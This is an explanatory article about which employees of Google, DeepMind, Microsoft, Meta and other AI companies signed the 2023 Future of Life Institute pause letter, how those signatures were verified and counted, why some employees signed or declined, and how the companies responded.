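# AI company employees who signed the 2023 pause letter, and how their employers responded

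## What the letter asked for and how signatures were collected

*Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter*, commonly known as the pause letter, called in March 2023 for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wrote the letter and collected the signatures. The best-known signers, such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked outside the leading AI companies. A few others worked for companies whose training FLI wanted to pause, including Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. They signed as individuals and listed their employers only to identify themselves.

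FLI was founded in 2014. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, about an earlier FLI letter, named the people behind the group as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University and Viktoriya (Victoria) Krakovna, then at Harvard. By 2023 Tegmark was FLI's president. Some critics were suspicious of the campaign because the Musk Foundation was a major donor, but according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

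Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signers had no part in writing it and learned of it only when someone asked them to sign, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023).

### The demand

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which is still online, is under a thousand words long. Its central request was for "all AI labs" to immediately stop, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". AI labs here means companies, or divisions of companies, that train large general-purpose AI models. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market, two weeks before the letter. Training is the stage at which a company fits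 a model to very large amounts of data, before any customer uses it, so the request concerned future models.

The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". FLI suspected that the labs would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone. A commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. In support, the letter quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and FLI replied that the point had come.

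During the pause the labs and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts to audit and oversee them. The standard was high: any system built under the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research was to turn meanwhile towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a list of measures:

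- new regulatory authorities for AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other means of telling real content from synthetic;
- auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

FLI conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months.

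The letter said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not agree on a pause quickly. FLI did not name the governments or legal powers it had in mind, or explain how anyone would verify that a lab had stopped.

FLI stated in the letter that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and it added in the FAQ that companies could keep selling and using systems already on the market. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched in November 2022, could stay online, as could GPT-4. Most AI researchers, including most of those at the large companies, could have carried on with their work, because only a handful of firms had the means to train anything bigger than GPT-4.

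The threshold was vague because FLI gave no measure of a model's power in the letter. Kahn (2023) pointed this out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, the day after the letter's release, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the same complaint to Reuters. FLI replied in the FAQ that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some limit, but it proposed no number. Rival labs also could not look up GPT-4's figure and stay below it, because OpenAI had withheld the details of the model from its technical report. Akhil (2023) remarked on this omission that same week in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

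WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes an earlier draft of the letter that included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" in the training to be paused. The final text lacks those words, and WIRED appended a note that the draft had contained an error.

### The companies in March 2023

OpenAI is the only AI lab that FLI named in the body of the letter. Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Musk left its board in 2018, and OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm and took investment from Microsoft. By March 2023 Microsoft had put in $10 billion and was using OpenAI's models in Bing. A Microsoft employee who signed was therefore asking for a halt at a company that Microsoft financed and whose models it sold.

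Google had invented some of the techniques behind GPT-4 and built strong language models of its own, but until 2023 it held them back over ethical concerns. In response to ChatGPT, by late March it had released a competing chatbot, Bard, and opened a language model called PaLM to outside developers. DeepMind, an AI lab that Google owned, was still a separate subsidiary, so signers who listed "DeepMind" as their employer worked for a different organisation from those who listed "Google", though both had the same owner.

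The letter's call to "all AI labs" covered Meta, whose language model LLaMA had leaked onto a file-sharing network within days of its release, and Anthropic, a start-up formed by former OpenAI researchers that was building its own large language models. It also covered smaller labs, and the heads of two of them signed: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which had helped create an image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

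### How names reached the list

FLI first sent personal invitations to hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry, and had their signatures weeks before publishing the letter, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT student paper based on a survey of early signers. Everyone else could sign through a form on FLI's website.

The letter is dated 22 March, but most of the public saw it about a week later. FLI had sent it to journalists under embargo, and the first major press reports appeared on the night of 28 March. Before then, someone shared the page on social media, and others began signing it with names that were not their own.

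False signatures for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended, Gorrell reported for the news site Pirate Wires. Altman's entry implied that he wanted his own company to stop. Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it heard of them. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo, and the rapper Ja Rule was also listed near the top.

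Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported two more false signatures, one in the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and one in the name of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. For anyone trying to find company employees on the list, the LeCun entry is a more useful warning than the Xi one because it was plausible, with a real person, job and employer behind the false signature.

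At first, FLI seems to have published signatures with little checking, since it took false names down after people had noticed them. Perrigo (2023) warned in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, TIME's report from the first night, that the magazine had not been able to verify that all the signatures were genuine.

When the list showed a little over 1,100 names, FLI posted a notice that it would keep collecting signatures but stop displaying new ones until its checks had caught up. It added that the signatures near the top were "all independently and directly verified". Vice was told that FLI had verified all signatories through direct communication, which is hard to reconcile with the notice. In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI again vouched only for the top of the list, writing that the people who "appear on top of the list are genuine". This narrower claim is safer to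 rely on, and it leaves less evidence that the names further down, where an ordinary engineer would usually appear, are genuine.

In a later, more detailed explanation on its website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls a signature "verified" if its staff have been in direct contact with the signer or if the signer has declared support publicly online. Every published signature, verified or not, goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the vetting team. The explanation is undated and does not mention the pause letter, so it is weak evidence of what FLI's staff did in the last days of March 2023.

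Names of genuine signatories also came off the list. Ken Holstein, who teaches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing. FLI still gives an email address for people who believe their signature is there by mistake. Copies of the list from different dates can therefore differ.

### What a listed affiliation proves

Many of the names are listed with an employer and job title, as the signer typed them. FLI's checks, even in their later and fuller form, are meant to establish whether the person really signed. Direct contact can confirm that, but an email check shows only that someone with access to an account confirmed the entry, and FLI does not mention requiring a work address. FLI also does not describe asking employers whether signers work there. Firm proof of a signer's job has to come from another source, such as an interview,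 a staff page or a public statement by the signer.

Even a correct affiliation does not show that managers knew of the signature, let alone approved of it. One engineer at a large technology company signed and then spoke to WIRED anonymously because he was not authorised to talk to the media. An affiliation with Google or Microsoft also does not show whether the person was involved in training large models, which was the work of a small part of either company.

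FLI acknowledged in the FAQ that not all signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers and received 37 contributions. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he had "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, who stayed anonymous, had not read the whole letter. Almost none of the respondents had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. The sample is too small and self-selected to establish how common such reservations were, or whether employees of the AI labs shared them.

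A missing name is also weak evidence that someone didn't sign. While FLI was holding back new signatures, a person could have signed without appearing on the page, and someone who signed but withdrew early may be missing from later copies.

### The number of signatures

Perrigo counted more than 1,000 names on the first night, Kahn gave more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters gave more than 1,800 by 31 March. The same day, Akhil told readers of FLI's newsletter that over 30,000 people had signed. Journalists were probably counting the names on display, while FLI was counting all the names it had received, since FLI's notice said that signatures were still coming in but no longer appeared on the page. The 1,800 figure has also caused some confusion because FLI's FAQ mentions "over 1800 CEOs" and over 1,500 professors, who together outnumber Reuters' total for all signatories. FLI kept updating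 the FAQ after 31 March, so its numbers may be later ones.

FLI's figure hardly moved after that. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) gave it as "more than 30,000", as did *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), which marked the letter's first anniversary. The counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 on 3 August 2026.

Some sources give a much higher number. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in June 2023 that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but gave no breakdown. The difference between names received and names published may explain this too, since the form could have received 50,000 entries, of which about 32,000 passed the filters and vetting. This is a guess, and the 50,000 figure may be a mistake. FLI's own totals from before and after the student paper are all close to 30,000,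 so 31,810 is the better figure for the published list.

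## Which company employees signed

Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all researchers at DeepMind, are the best-documented company employees on the list. They appeared among the first 25 names, in the part of the list that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) vouched for. FLI's PDF of the letter, dated 5 May 2023, also includes them in a sample of about 110 prominent signers, so none of the three seems to have withdrawn in the first six weeks. The German broadcaster DW also mentioned DeepMind researchers in its report on the letter's release.

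### The three DeepMind researchers

All three were safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and doing what people intend. They were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks.

Krakovna co-founded FLI, which published the letter, and worked at DeepMind, one of the companies it addressed. There is no evidence that she helped write the letter. Still, her signature is weaker evidence than Kenton's or Kumar's that the letter persuaded people at DeepMind, because she already had ties to FLI.

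In the year before the letter, Krakovna had summarised her team's opinions on the arguments that AGI would end in disaster. She had also tried to clarify a scenario known as the "sharp left turn", which her colleagues had interpreted differently. She split it into three claims: an AI system's abilities would jump suddenly instead of growing gradually, the methods for making it behave as intended would then stop working, and people would be unable to intervene. She thought the team should direct more of its research at the scenario if it was likely enough.

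Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, and Krakovna stayed on. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, from a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, lists her as a research scientist there. *Pacing the Frontier*, by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the signature list of a statement that AI company staff signed in July 2026, which includes Krakovna as a research scientist at Google.

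Kenton was a senior research scientist when he signed. In September 2023 he, Kumar and three colleagues published an explanation of "grokking", in which a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. Kenton went on to lead Google DeepMind's work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of an AI system that is better at the task than they are. He held that post when he signed the Red Lines appeal, and in July 2026 he was still leading a team at Google, by then under the name "amplified oversight".

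Kumar was a research scientist at Google DeepMind in 2023. When he later signed the Red Lines appeal, he described himself as a former research scientist in AGI safety at the company and gave no new employer.

### A count by company

Signers from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the parts of Google outside DeepMind appear only on the full list, not in FLI's sample of prominent signers. *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a copy on a private blog, preserves an early version of that list with 1,335 numbered entries. It still includes Ken Holstein, who soon withdrew his signature, so it probably dates from the last days of March 2023.

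The copy is usable but contains errors. Several people appear twice, and one entry repeats the description of the retired US senator Timothy Wirth word for word beside another person's name. The copy does match FLI's PDF on the names and job titles of the three DeepMind researchers. Its bigger limitation is that it has only 1,335 entries, about 4 per cent of FLI's later total. More employees may have signed afterwards, so the figures below are minimums for the final list.

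The count includes each person once, and only if their entry lists the company as a current employer. It excludes student researchers. It counts subsidiaries that trade under their own names, such as DeepMind and GitHub, separately from their parent companies, but counts Amazon Web Services, a division of Amazon, as Amazon.

| Company | Employees counted | Related entries left out |
|---|---|---|
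| DeepMind | 3 | None |
| Google | 4 | 2 former employees |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 former employee, 1 student researcher, 1 employee each of GitHub and LinkedIn |
| Meta | 3 | 1 former employee |
| Amazon | 2 | None |
| OpenAI | 0 | None |
| Anthropic | 0 | None |

That makes 18 people, just over 1 per cent of the entries. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reported only that the signers "seemingly" included people from Microsoft and Google.

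Among signers outside DeepMind, Christopher Reardon, Meta's head of design for responsible AI, had the job most relevant to the letter. According to Reardon's entry, Reardon had led the team that developed Meta's AI System Cards, documents that explain how its AI systems work. Reardon was 61st on the early list. FLI's sample from May leaves out almost all signers, so Reardon's absence from it does not indicate a withdrawal.

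Robert O'Callahan, a senior staff software engineer at Google, was previously a distinguished engineer at Mozilla. He listed his employer as Google when he signed the pause letter in March 2023, so he is counted there, although he listed Google DeepMind when he later signed the Red Lines appeal. Jennifer Waldern, a senior data scientist at Microsoft, also signed the Red Lines appeal and was still at Microsoft at the time.

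The other signers at Google were a research scientist and two software engineers. Those at Microsoft were three software engineers, an engineering manager and a customer account manager. A machine learning engineer and a software engineer signed from Meta, and an engineering leader and a software engineer signed from Amazon. None of these employees is listed as training large language models, though someone with a title like "software engineer" could have done that work.

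Microsoft's total depends most on the counting rule. One name appears twice, first as a senior test engineer at Microsoft and a few entries later with "ex." in front of Microsoft and two other companies. The second entry looks like a correction, so the count excludes this person. If subsidiaries counted towards their owners, Microsoft would have eight signers instead of six, and Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, would have seven. The GitHub employee was a staff software engineer on Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, and so probably worked closer to the letter's subject than most of Microsoft's six.

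By either count, the signers were a tiny share of their companies' workforces. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2022, Meta about 86,000 and Amazon over 1.5 million, while Microsoft had reported about 221,000 that summer. On the early list, about one in 27,000 employees signed at Alphabet, one in 29,000 at Meta, one in 37,000 at Microsoft and fewer than one in 700,000 at Amazon. These ratios are a poor guide to opinion among AI researchers, because most of the employees sold advertising, ran data centres, packed parcels or did other work far from AI training. DeepMind is a better test because its whole business was AI. It had more than 1,000 employees, and its three signers made up fewer than one in 300 of them.

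### The other DeepMind signers

Probably more than three DeepMind employees signed. A few weeks after the letter came out, readers of FLI's list counted seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind. They seem to have used a later version of the list, since it had an entry for OpenAI that the blog copy lacks. Seven would still be fewer than one in 140 of DeepMind's staff.

The readers did not publish the seven names, so four people remain unidentified. Some may have signed after the blogger made the copy. Others may be in it without an employer, since more than a hundred of its entries contain only a name.

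One of those bare names is János Kramár. He co-authored the grokking study that Kenton and Kumar published six months after the letter, and in July 2026 he was a senior research engineer at Google. He was therefore very likely at DeepMind in March 2023, which would make him its fourth signer, though his entry does not confirm this. The other three bare names remain unidentified.

The same method can easily mislead. Another signatory who gave no employer shares a name with someone who worked at Anthropic in July 2026. Even if they are the same person, that job does not show where they worked in 2023. The evidence for Kramár is stronger only because it includes a paper from 2023.

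### Company heads

A count of employees should exclude Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, because as chief executives of Stability AI and Conjecture they could stop training at their own companies, while a scientist at DeepMind or an engineer at Microsoft could only ask for a halt. Mostaque's signature is among the better confirmed. Gorrell reported that a Reuters journalist had checked it, and Mostaque defended the letter to WIRED.

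Three of Leahy's employees at Conjecture were also on the early list: Andrea Miotti, the head of strategy and governance, along with a machine learning engineer and a policy analyst. Conjecture was a small start-up, but it had more employees on the list than Amazon. Their position was unusual because their chief executive had publicly taken the same side. By the time of the Red Lines appeal, Miotti was running a campaign group called ControlAI, and Leahy still headed Conjecture.

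### OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody on the early list gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. The later version included one supposed research scientist at OpenAI. The readers who counted seven people at DeepMind first recorded this as OpenAI's only signature, then changed their figure to "probably 0" after one of them looked up the name and found no LinkedIn or Google Scholar profile connecting it with OpenAI.

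The readers also thought it odd that exactly one person from OpenAI appeared to have signed. Several people there were known to worry about the risks of AI, so the readers would have expected either a handful of signatures or, if the company or its staff had decided against signing, none. This argument is weaker than the one about the missing profile, because one person can always sign when colleagues don't. FLI's early trouble with false names is a better reason for doubt. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust the list at all, since it was "basically impossible to vet".

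Probably no OpenAI employees signed the letter, but this isn't certain, because a real employee with no public profile would have left the same evidence. The readers counted no signatories from Anthropic, with no disputed entries.

Both companies were small, so their lack of signers is less striking than it looks. OpenAI had about 770 employees by November 2023, after months of growth. If its staff had signed at the same rate as DeepMind's, it would have had about five signers at most, and fewer at its size in March. The absence of signatures alone therefore cannot show that either company told its staff not to sign.

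The leaders of the largest labs did not sign the pause letter, but several signed a different statement two months later. The 22-word statement warned of the risk of human extinction from AI but did not ask for a pause. Its signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, according to Fortune (2023). Nobody from Meta signed it, although three Meta employees had signed the pause letter.

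Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign a later statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it, a more drastic demand than a six-month pause. FLI's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Meta had no signers this time.

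The numbers were far larger in July 2026, though they are not comparable with those of 2023. Akrolsmir's copy of the list has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signers, and 267 people signed without showing their names. The request was also milder. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party.

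Judging by matching names, at least four people who signed the pause letter in 2023 as students or as employees elsewhere were working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by July 2026. One of them, Micah Carroll, signed as a PhD student at Berkeley and later worked on misalignment at OpenAI, so a count based on signers' present jobs would wrongly include him among the OpenAI employees who signed. In a public comment on the 2026 statement, he wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

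## Why some employees signed and others did not

The best first-hand evidence of why a company employee signed is a blog post by Robert O'Callahan, the senior staff software engineer at Google. He posted his reasons on 3 April 2023, less than a week after the letter's release.

### O'Callahan's reasons

O'Callahan (2023) opened *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* with a disclaimer that he worked for Google but was giving his personal opinion, not Google's position. He signed because he agreed with what the letter said and thought the actions it advocated were "very likely to be beneficial".

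He then denied signing because he was a fan of FLI, Elon Musk or anyone else on the list, to build hype around large language models, or to give one company an advantage over another. Critics had some grounds for suspecting the last motive in a Google employee, since Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and a pause would have given it time. His denial is the only evidence that this played no part. He also denied wanting to give academics time to publish papers. He told Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, that this suggestion was beneath him.

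O'Callahan did not expect the pause to happen, although he would have been "delighted" if it had. He also did not think it would solve every problem. He hoped the risks would get much more attention and that governments and the industry would start to take regulation seriously. He found it absurd that food and drugs had safety rules when AI did not.

O'Callahan divided the worries of the letter's supporters into three kinds. The gravest was that AI would destroy humanity because nobody could solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI's aims match people's. He doubted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's belief that this was certain to happen, but thought the possibility alone was a good reason to adopt the letter's measures and more. He thought social and economic trouble, such as mass unemployment, was also reason enough to slow down, because AI's abilities could grow faster than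 people could learn new skills. He placed the malicious use of powerful AI for scams, hacking and warfare between these two, and thought society would need time to build defences against it.

The blogger thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter but faulted it for mixing worries about propaganda and jobs with the fear of losing control to machines, because these problems call for very different remedies. O'Callahan did not object to the mix, and held that someone who accepted only one of the worries already had a reason to want slower change.

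O'Callahan called most of the arguments against a pause very shallow. The two he took most seriously were competition from China and a sudden jump in AI's abilities after a pause, but neither changed his mind. His post used no inside knowledge of Google's models, only arguments that any well-informed programmer could have made, so it is evidence of what one employee believed, but not of what Google's staff knew.

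### Other company signers

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, two of the three DeepMind safety researchers who signed, do not seem to have publicly explained why. thezvi listed prominent supporters of the letter and gave their reasons where he knew them, but he described Krakovna only as a researcher he respected a lot.

In earlier comments on opinions that her team had published in 2022, Krakovna said that its members disagreed most with the idea that one group might have to use its own artificial general intelligence to stop everyone else from launching a dangerous one. She was more hopeful about cooperation, which she thought was possible between Western AI companies and "definitely worth trying", though harder to achieve worldwide. A joint pause would fit that view, but she was not talking about the letter. Others on her team shared her objection, and few people at DeepMind signed, so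 that opinion alone cannot explain why someone signed.

The list gives names and usually jobs for Zachary Kenton, Meta's Christopher Reardon and the other company signers, but not their reasons for signing. It is hard to infer those reasons from their jobs. Reardon, for example, worked on responsible AI, a field that covers anything from biased software to misinformation, and could have signed over any of these issues or something else. The Future of Life Institute's arguments can't stand in for the signers' reasons either, because its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) begin with a warning that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

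Some of the company signers continued to support slowing AI down. O'Callahan, like Krakovna and Kenton, is on akrolsmir's copy of the July 2026 list. Gabriel Nunes, a software engineer at Meta who had signed the pause letter, is apparently on it too. The 2026 statement did not ask for an immediate pause, so these signatures do not show what the same people had hoped for in 2023.

### The MIT study of early signers

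Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students, collected reasons from a larger group in April and May 2023. They emailed the first hundred signers with publicly available addresses, and added nearly every early signer connected with MIT because an email from a fellow MIT address was sure to arrive. They asked each for a half-hour interview and offered two online forms to those who lacked time. They contacted 143 people and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent. They spoke to 21 signers personally.

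The longer form had 20 questions, including what had made people sign, what outcome they wanted and what they thought should happen next. The shorter form had 11. On both forms, respondents also rated statements from 1 to 5, including that the letter reflected their own thoughts, that misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use, that a moratorium was necessary and that one would happen.

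Many interviewees sympathised with the call for a pause but had little hope of getting one. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed had really expected a pause. Another signer wrote on an online forum that they might not have signed if a pause had seemed likely, and that they mainly wanted governments and the public to start thinking about regulation.

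All the respondents thought AI was developing too fast, but they hoped the letter would achieve different things. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to push regulators to act or to get the public's attention. Moshe Vardi objected to almost every line but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Most respondents did not share the more apocalyptic fears in the letter. James Koppel, who founded a business that trains programmers, did, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

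None of the respondents whose jobs Struckman and Kupiec list worked at an AI lab at the time. The closest was Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI. Yu-Ting Kuo, who also spoke to them, had been a corporate vice-president at Microsoft, but he retired in 2021 and did not sign the letter. About ten contributors stayed anonymous, and any of them could have worked at a lab.

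Struckman and Kupiec may well have written to company employees. Krakovna, Kenton, Kumar and Reardon were among the first 61 names on the *List of Signatories in the Letter*, so the students probably sent an invitation to any of them who had a public email address. None of the four is among the 27 people the students thank by name.

The study therefore shows almost nothing about why employees signed. Its respondents were mostly academics, who risked less by criticising Google or Microsoft than those companies' employees did. It is limited evidence even about the early signers as a whole, because nearly three-quarters of those contacted did not take part and MIT was over-represented. Struckman and Kupiec let interviewees check and approve how the paper represented them, so the individual statements are more reliable than generalisations from them. O'Callahan's doubts about a pause match what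 most respondents said, but he is only one employee.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, was a vice-president and engineering fellow at Google when the letter came out. He did not sign it, although he agreed with much of its message, and he left the company about a month later. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

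Geoffrey Hinton stayed silent partly because of his job at Google. According to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), he made it a principle never to air grievances about his employer in public, and had once taken a concern privately to Google co-founder Sergey Brin. After resigning, he told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business. In remarks reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, he added that he could not do that while Google was paying him.

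This was apparently his own rule, not an order from Google. DW reported that he denied he had left to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton also disagreed with the letter's central request. Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he told CNN he had not signed because he opposed a halt in the United States while China and other countries carried on. The article wrongly names Meta's Yann LeCun as a signer, but it cites a specific interview for Hinton's reason.

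Hinton's objection about China probably explains his missing signature better than his rule about his employer does. The objection concerned the letter itself, while the rule covered public criticism of any kind. He also gave the objection after resigning, when he no longer had to consider Google's interests. At the end of May he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which did not call for a pause.

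LeCun also disagreed with the letter's substance, but more fundamentally. In the same article, he rejected the idea that machines would dominate people just because they were smarter.

### The silence at OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is confirmed to have signed. In April 2023, readers who had counted the signatures by company said they did not know whether the two companies had told their staff not to sign, whether there was some legal reason, or whether the staff thought the letter was a bad idea.

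No known document or employee's account suggests that the companies told employees not to sign. A general ban on signing open letters is unlikely, because people from both companies signed the extinction statement two months later. Time noted that its signers held powerful positions in the management, research and policy teams of AI labs, and named Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI among them. But these signatures are weak evidence about whether employees were free to sign the pause letter, because OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement himself and it made no demand on the company.

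FLI's superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a better comparison, because it called for a ban and the companies' leaders did not sign it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two signers were current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and FLI later counted ten. By then, staff could evidently sign such a demand without their leaders, but the rules or the mood may have been different in 2023. The hundreds of signatures in July 2026 are weaker evidence of employees' independence, because both companies officially endorsed that statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

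Legal caution is a plausible reason for not signing, but it also lacks direct evidence. One commenter on the readers' count suggested antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and mentioned clothing companies that regulators had raided after the companies discussed slowing fashion cycles. That might explain why a company would avoid commenting on a joint pause, but it explains much less about an employee's decision whether to sign in a personal capacity, since one person's signature is not an agreement between companies. In a comment on akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named antitrust rules as an obstacle to coordination, but still signed in a personal capacity.

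Confidentiality agreements are another possible legal obstacle. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about AI's risks. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Signing the pause letter did not require revealing secrets, but such agreements could have made staff nervous about any public statement. There is no sign that they kept any particular person from signing.

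Disagreement with the letter is the best-supported explanation for why some employees did not sign, though most of the evidence is indirect. The leaders of both companies refused to sign, and Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI, had publicly belittled the letter's motives. OpenAI's staff in particular could also have shared a worry, reported by thezvi, that a pause would make OpenAI lose its lead. That would matter to anyone who trusted OpenAI more than its rivals to slow down at the right time. thezvi himself thought six months was too short to make a difference. No OpenAI employee is known to have given this worry as a reason for not signing.

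Comments on the 2026 statement show that people at these companies could worry about AI and still not want a pause. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the pace of development dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI thought the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. These comments came three years after the pause letter, when AI was far more capable, and neither person was explaining a decision made in 2023.

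Some people did not sign even though they were concerned about AI. Yudkowsky, who feared extinction more than almost anyone, refused because he thought a six-month pause was far too weak. A forum critic liked the idea of a pause and would have signed a narrower letter, but objected to this letter's reliance on government and its demand for proof of safety. Some people at OpenAI or Anthropic may have had similar objections.

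FLI's choice of whom to invite may also explain part of the difference between DeepMind and the other two companies. Krakovna had co-founded FLI, and all three DeepMind researchers appear high on the list of signatories, which suggests that FLI invited them before the letter was public. Without FLI's invitation list, it is impossible to tell whether people at OpenAI and Anthropic declined an invitation or never received one.

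## How the companies responded

None of the leading AI labs agreed to pause. On 29 March 2023, the morning after the first press reports on the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented, according to Kahn. Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that they had still said little a day later.

Anthropic answered sooner. Its spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful "that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to making AI safer, and referred Fortune to a post on safety that the company had already published. The spokesperson did not say whether Anthropic supported a pause.

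### Google

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded in an interview that the podcast Hard Fork released on 31 March. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he said this would mean little if other companies carried on. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*.

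Pichai was polite about the letter but did not commit Google to anything. He thought it was meant to start a conversation, and he liked its spirit. He agreed that AI needed regulation, and when the interviewers asked whether it could destroy humanity, he accepted that it was possible.

Pichai's objection was a good reason for Google not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to reject the letter, because FLI had asked for a joint pause, with governments imposing it if necessary. He could have asked governments for a moratorium but didn't.

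Andrew Ng, the founder of the AI company Landing AI, also thought that only governments could enforce a pause, but he saw this as a reason to oppose one. He called it "awful innovation policy" for governments to halt technologies they did not understand. Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House's science and technology office, did not sound eager to try. She said that week that people were talking about pulling the plug, but "I'm not sure there is a single plug".

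### OpenAI

At an MIT event in mid-April, Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). His complaint was reasonable, given how vague FLI's threshold was.

Altman said that, contrary to the early draft of the letter, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. This did not commit OpenAI to the pause FLI wanted, which covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. Altman also did not say when training might begin.

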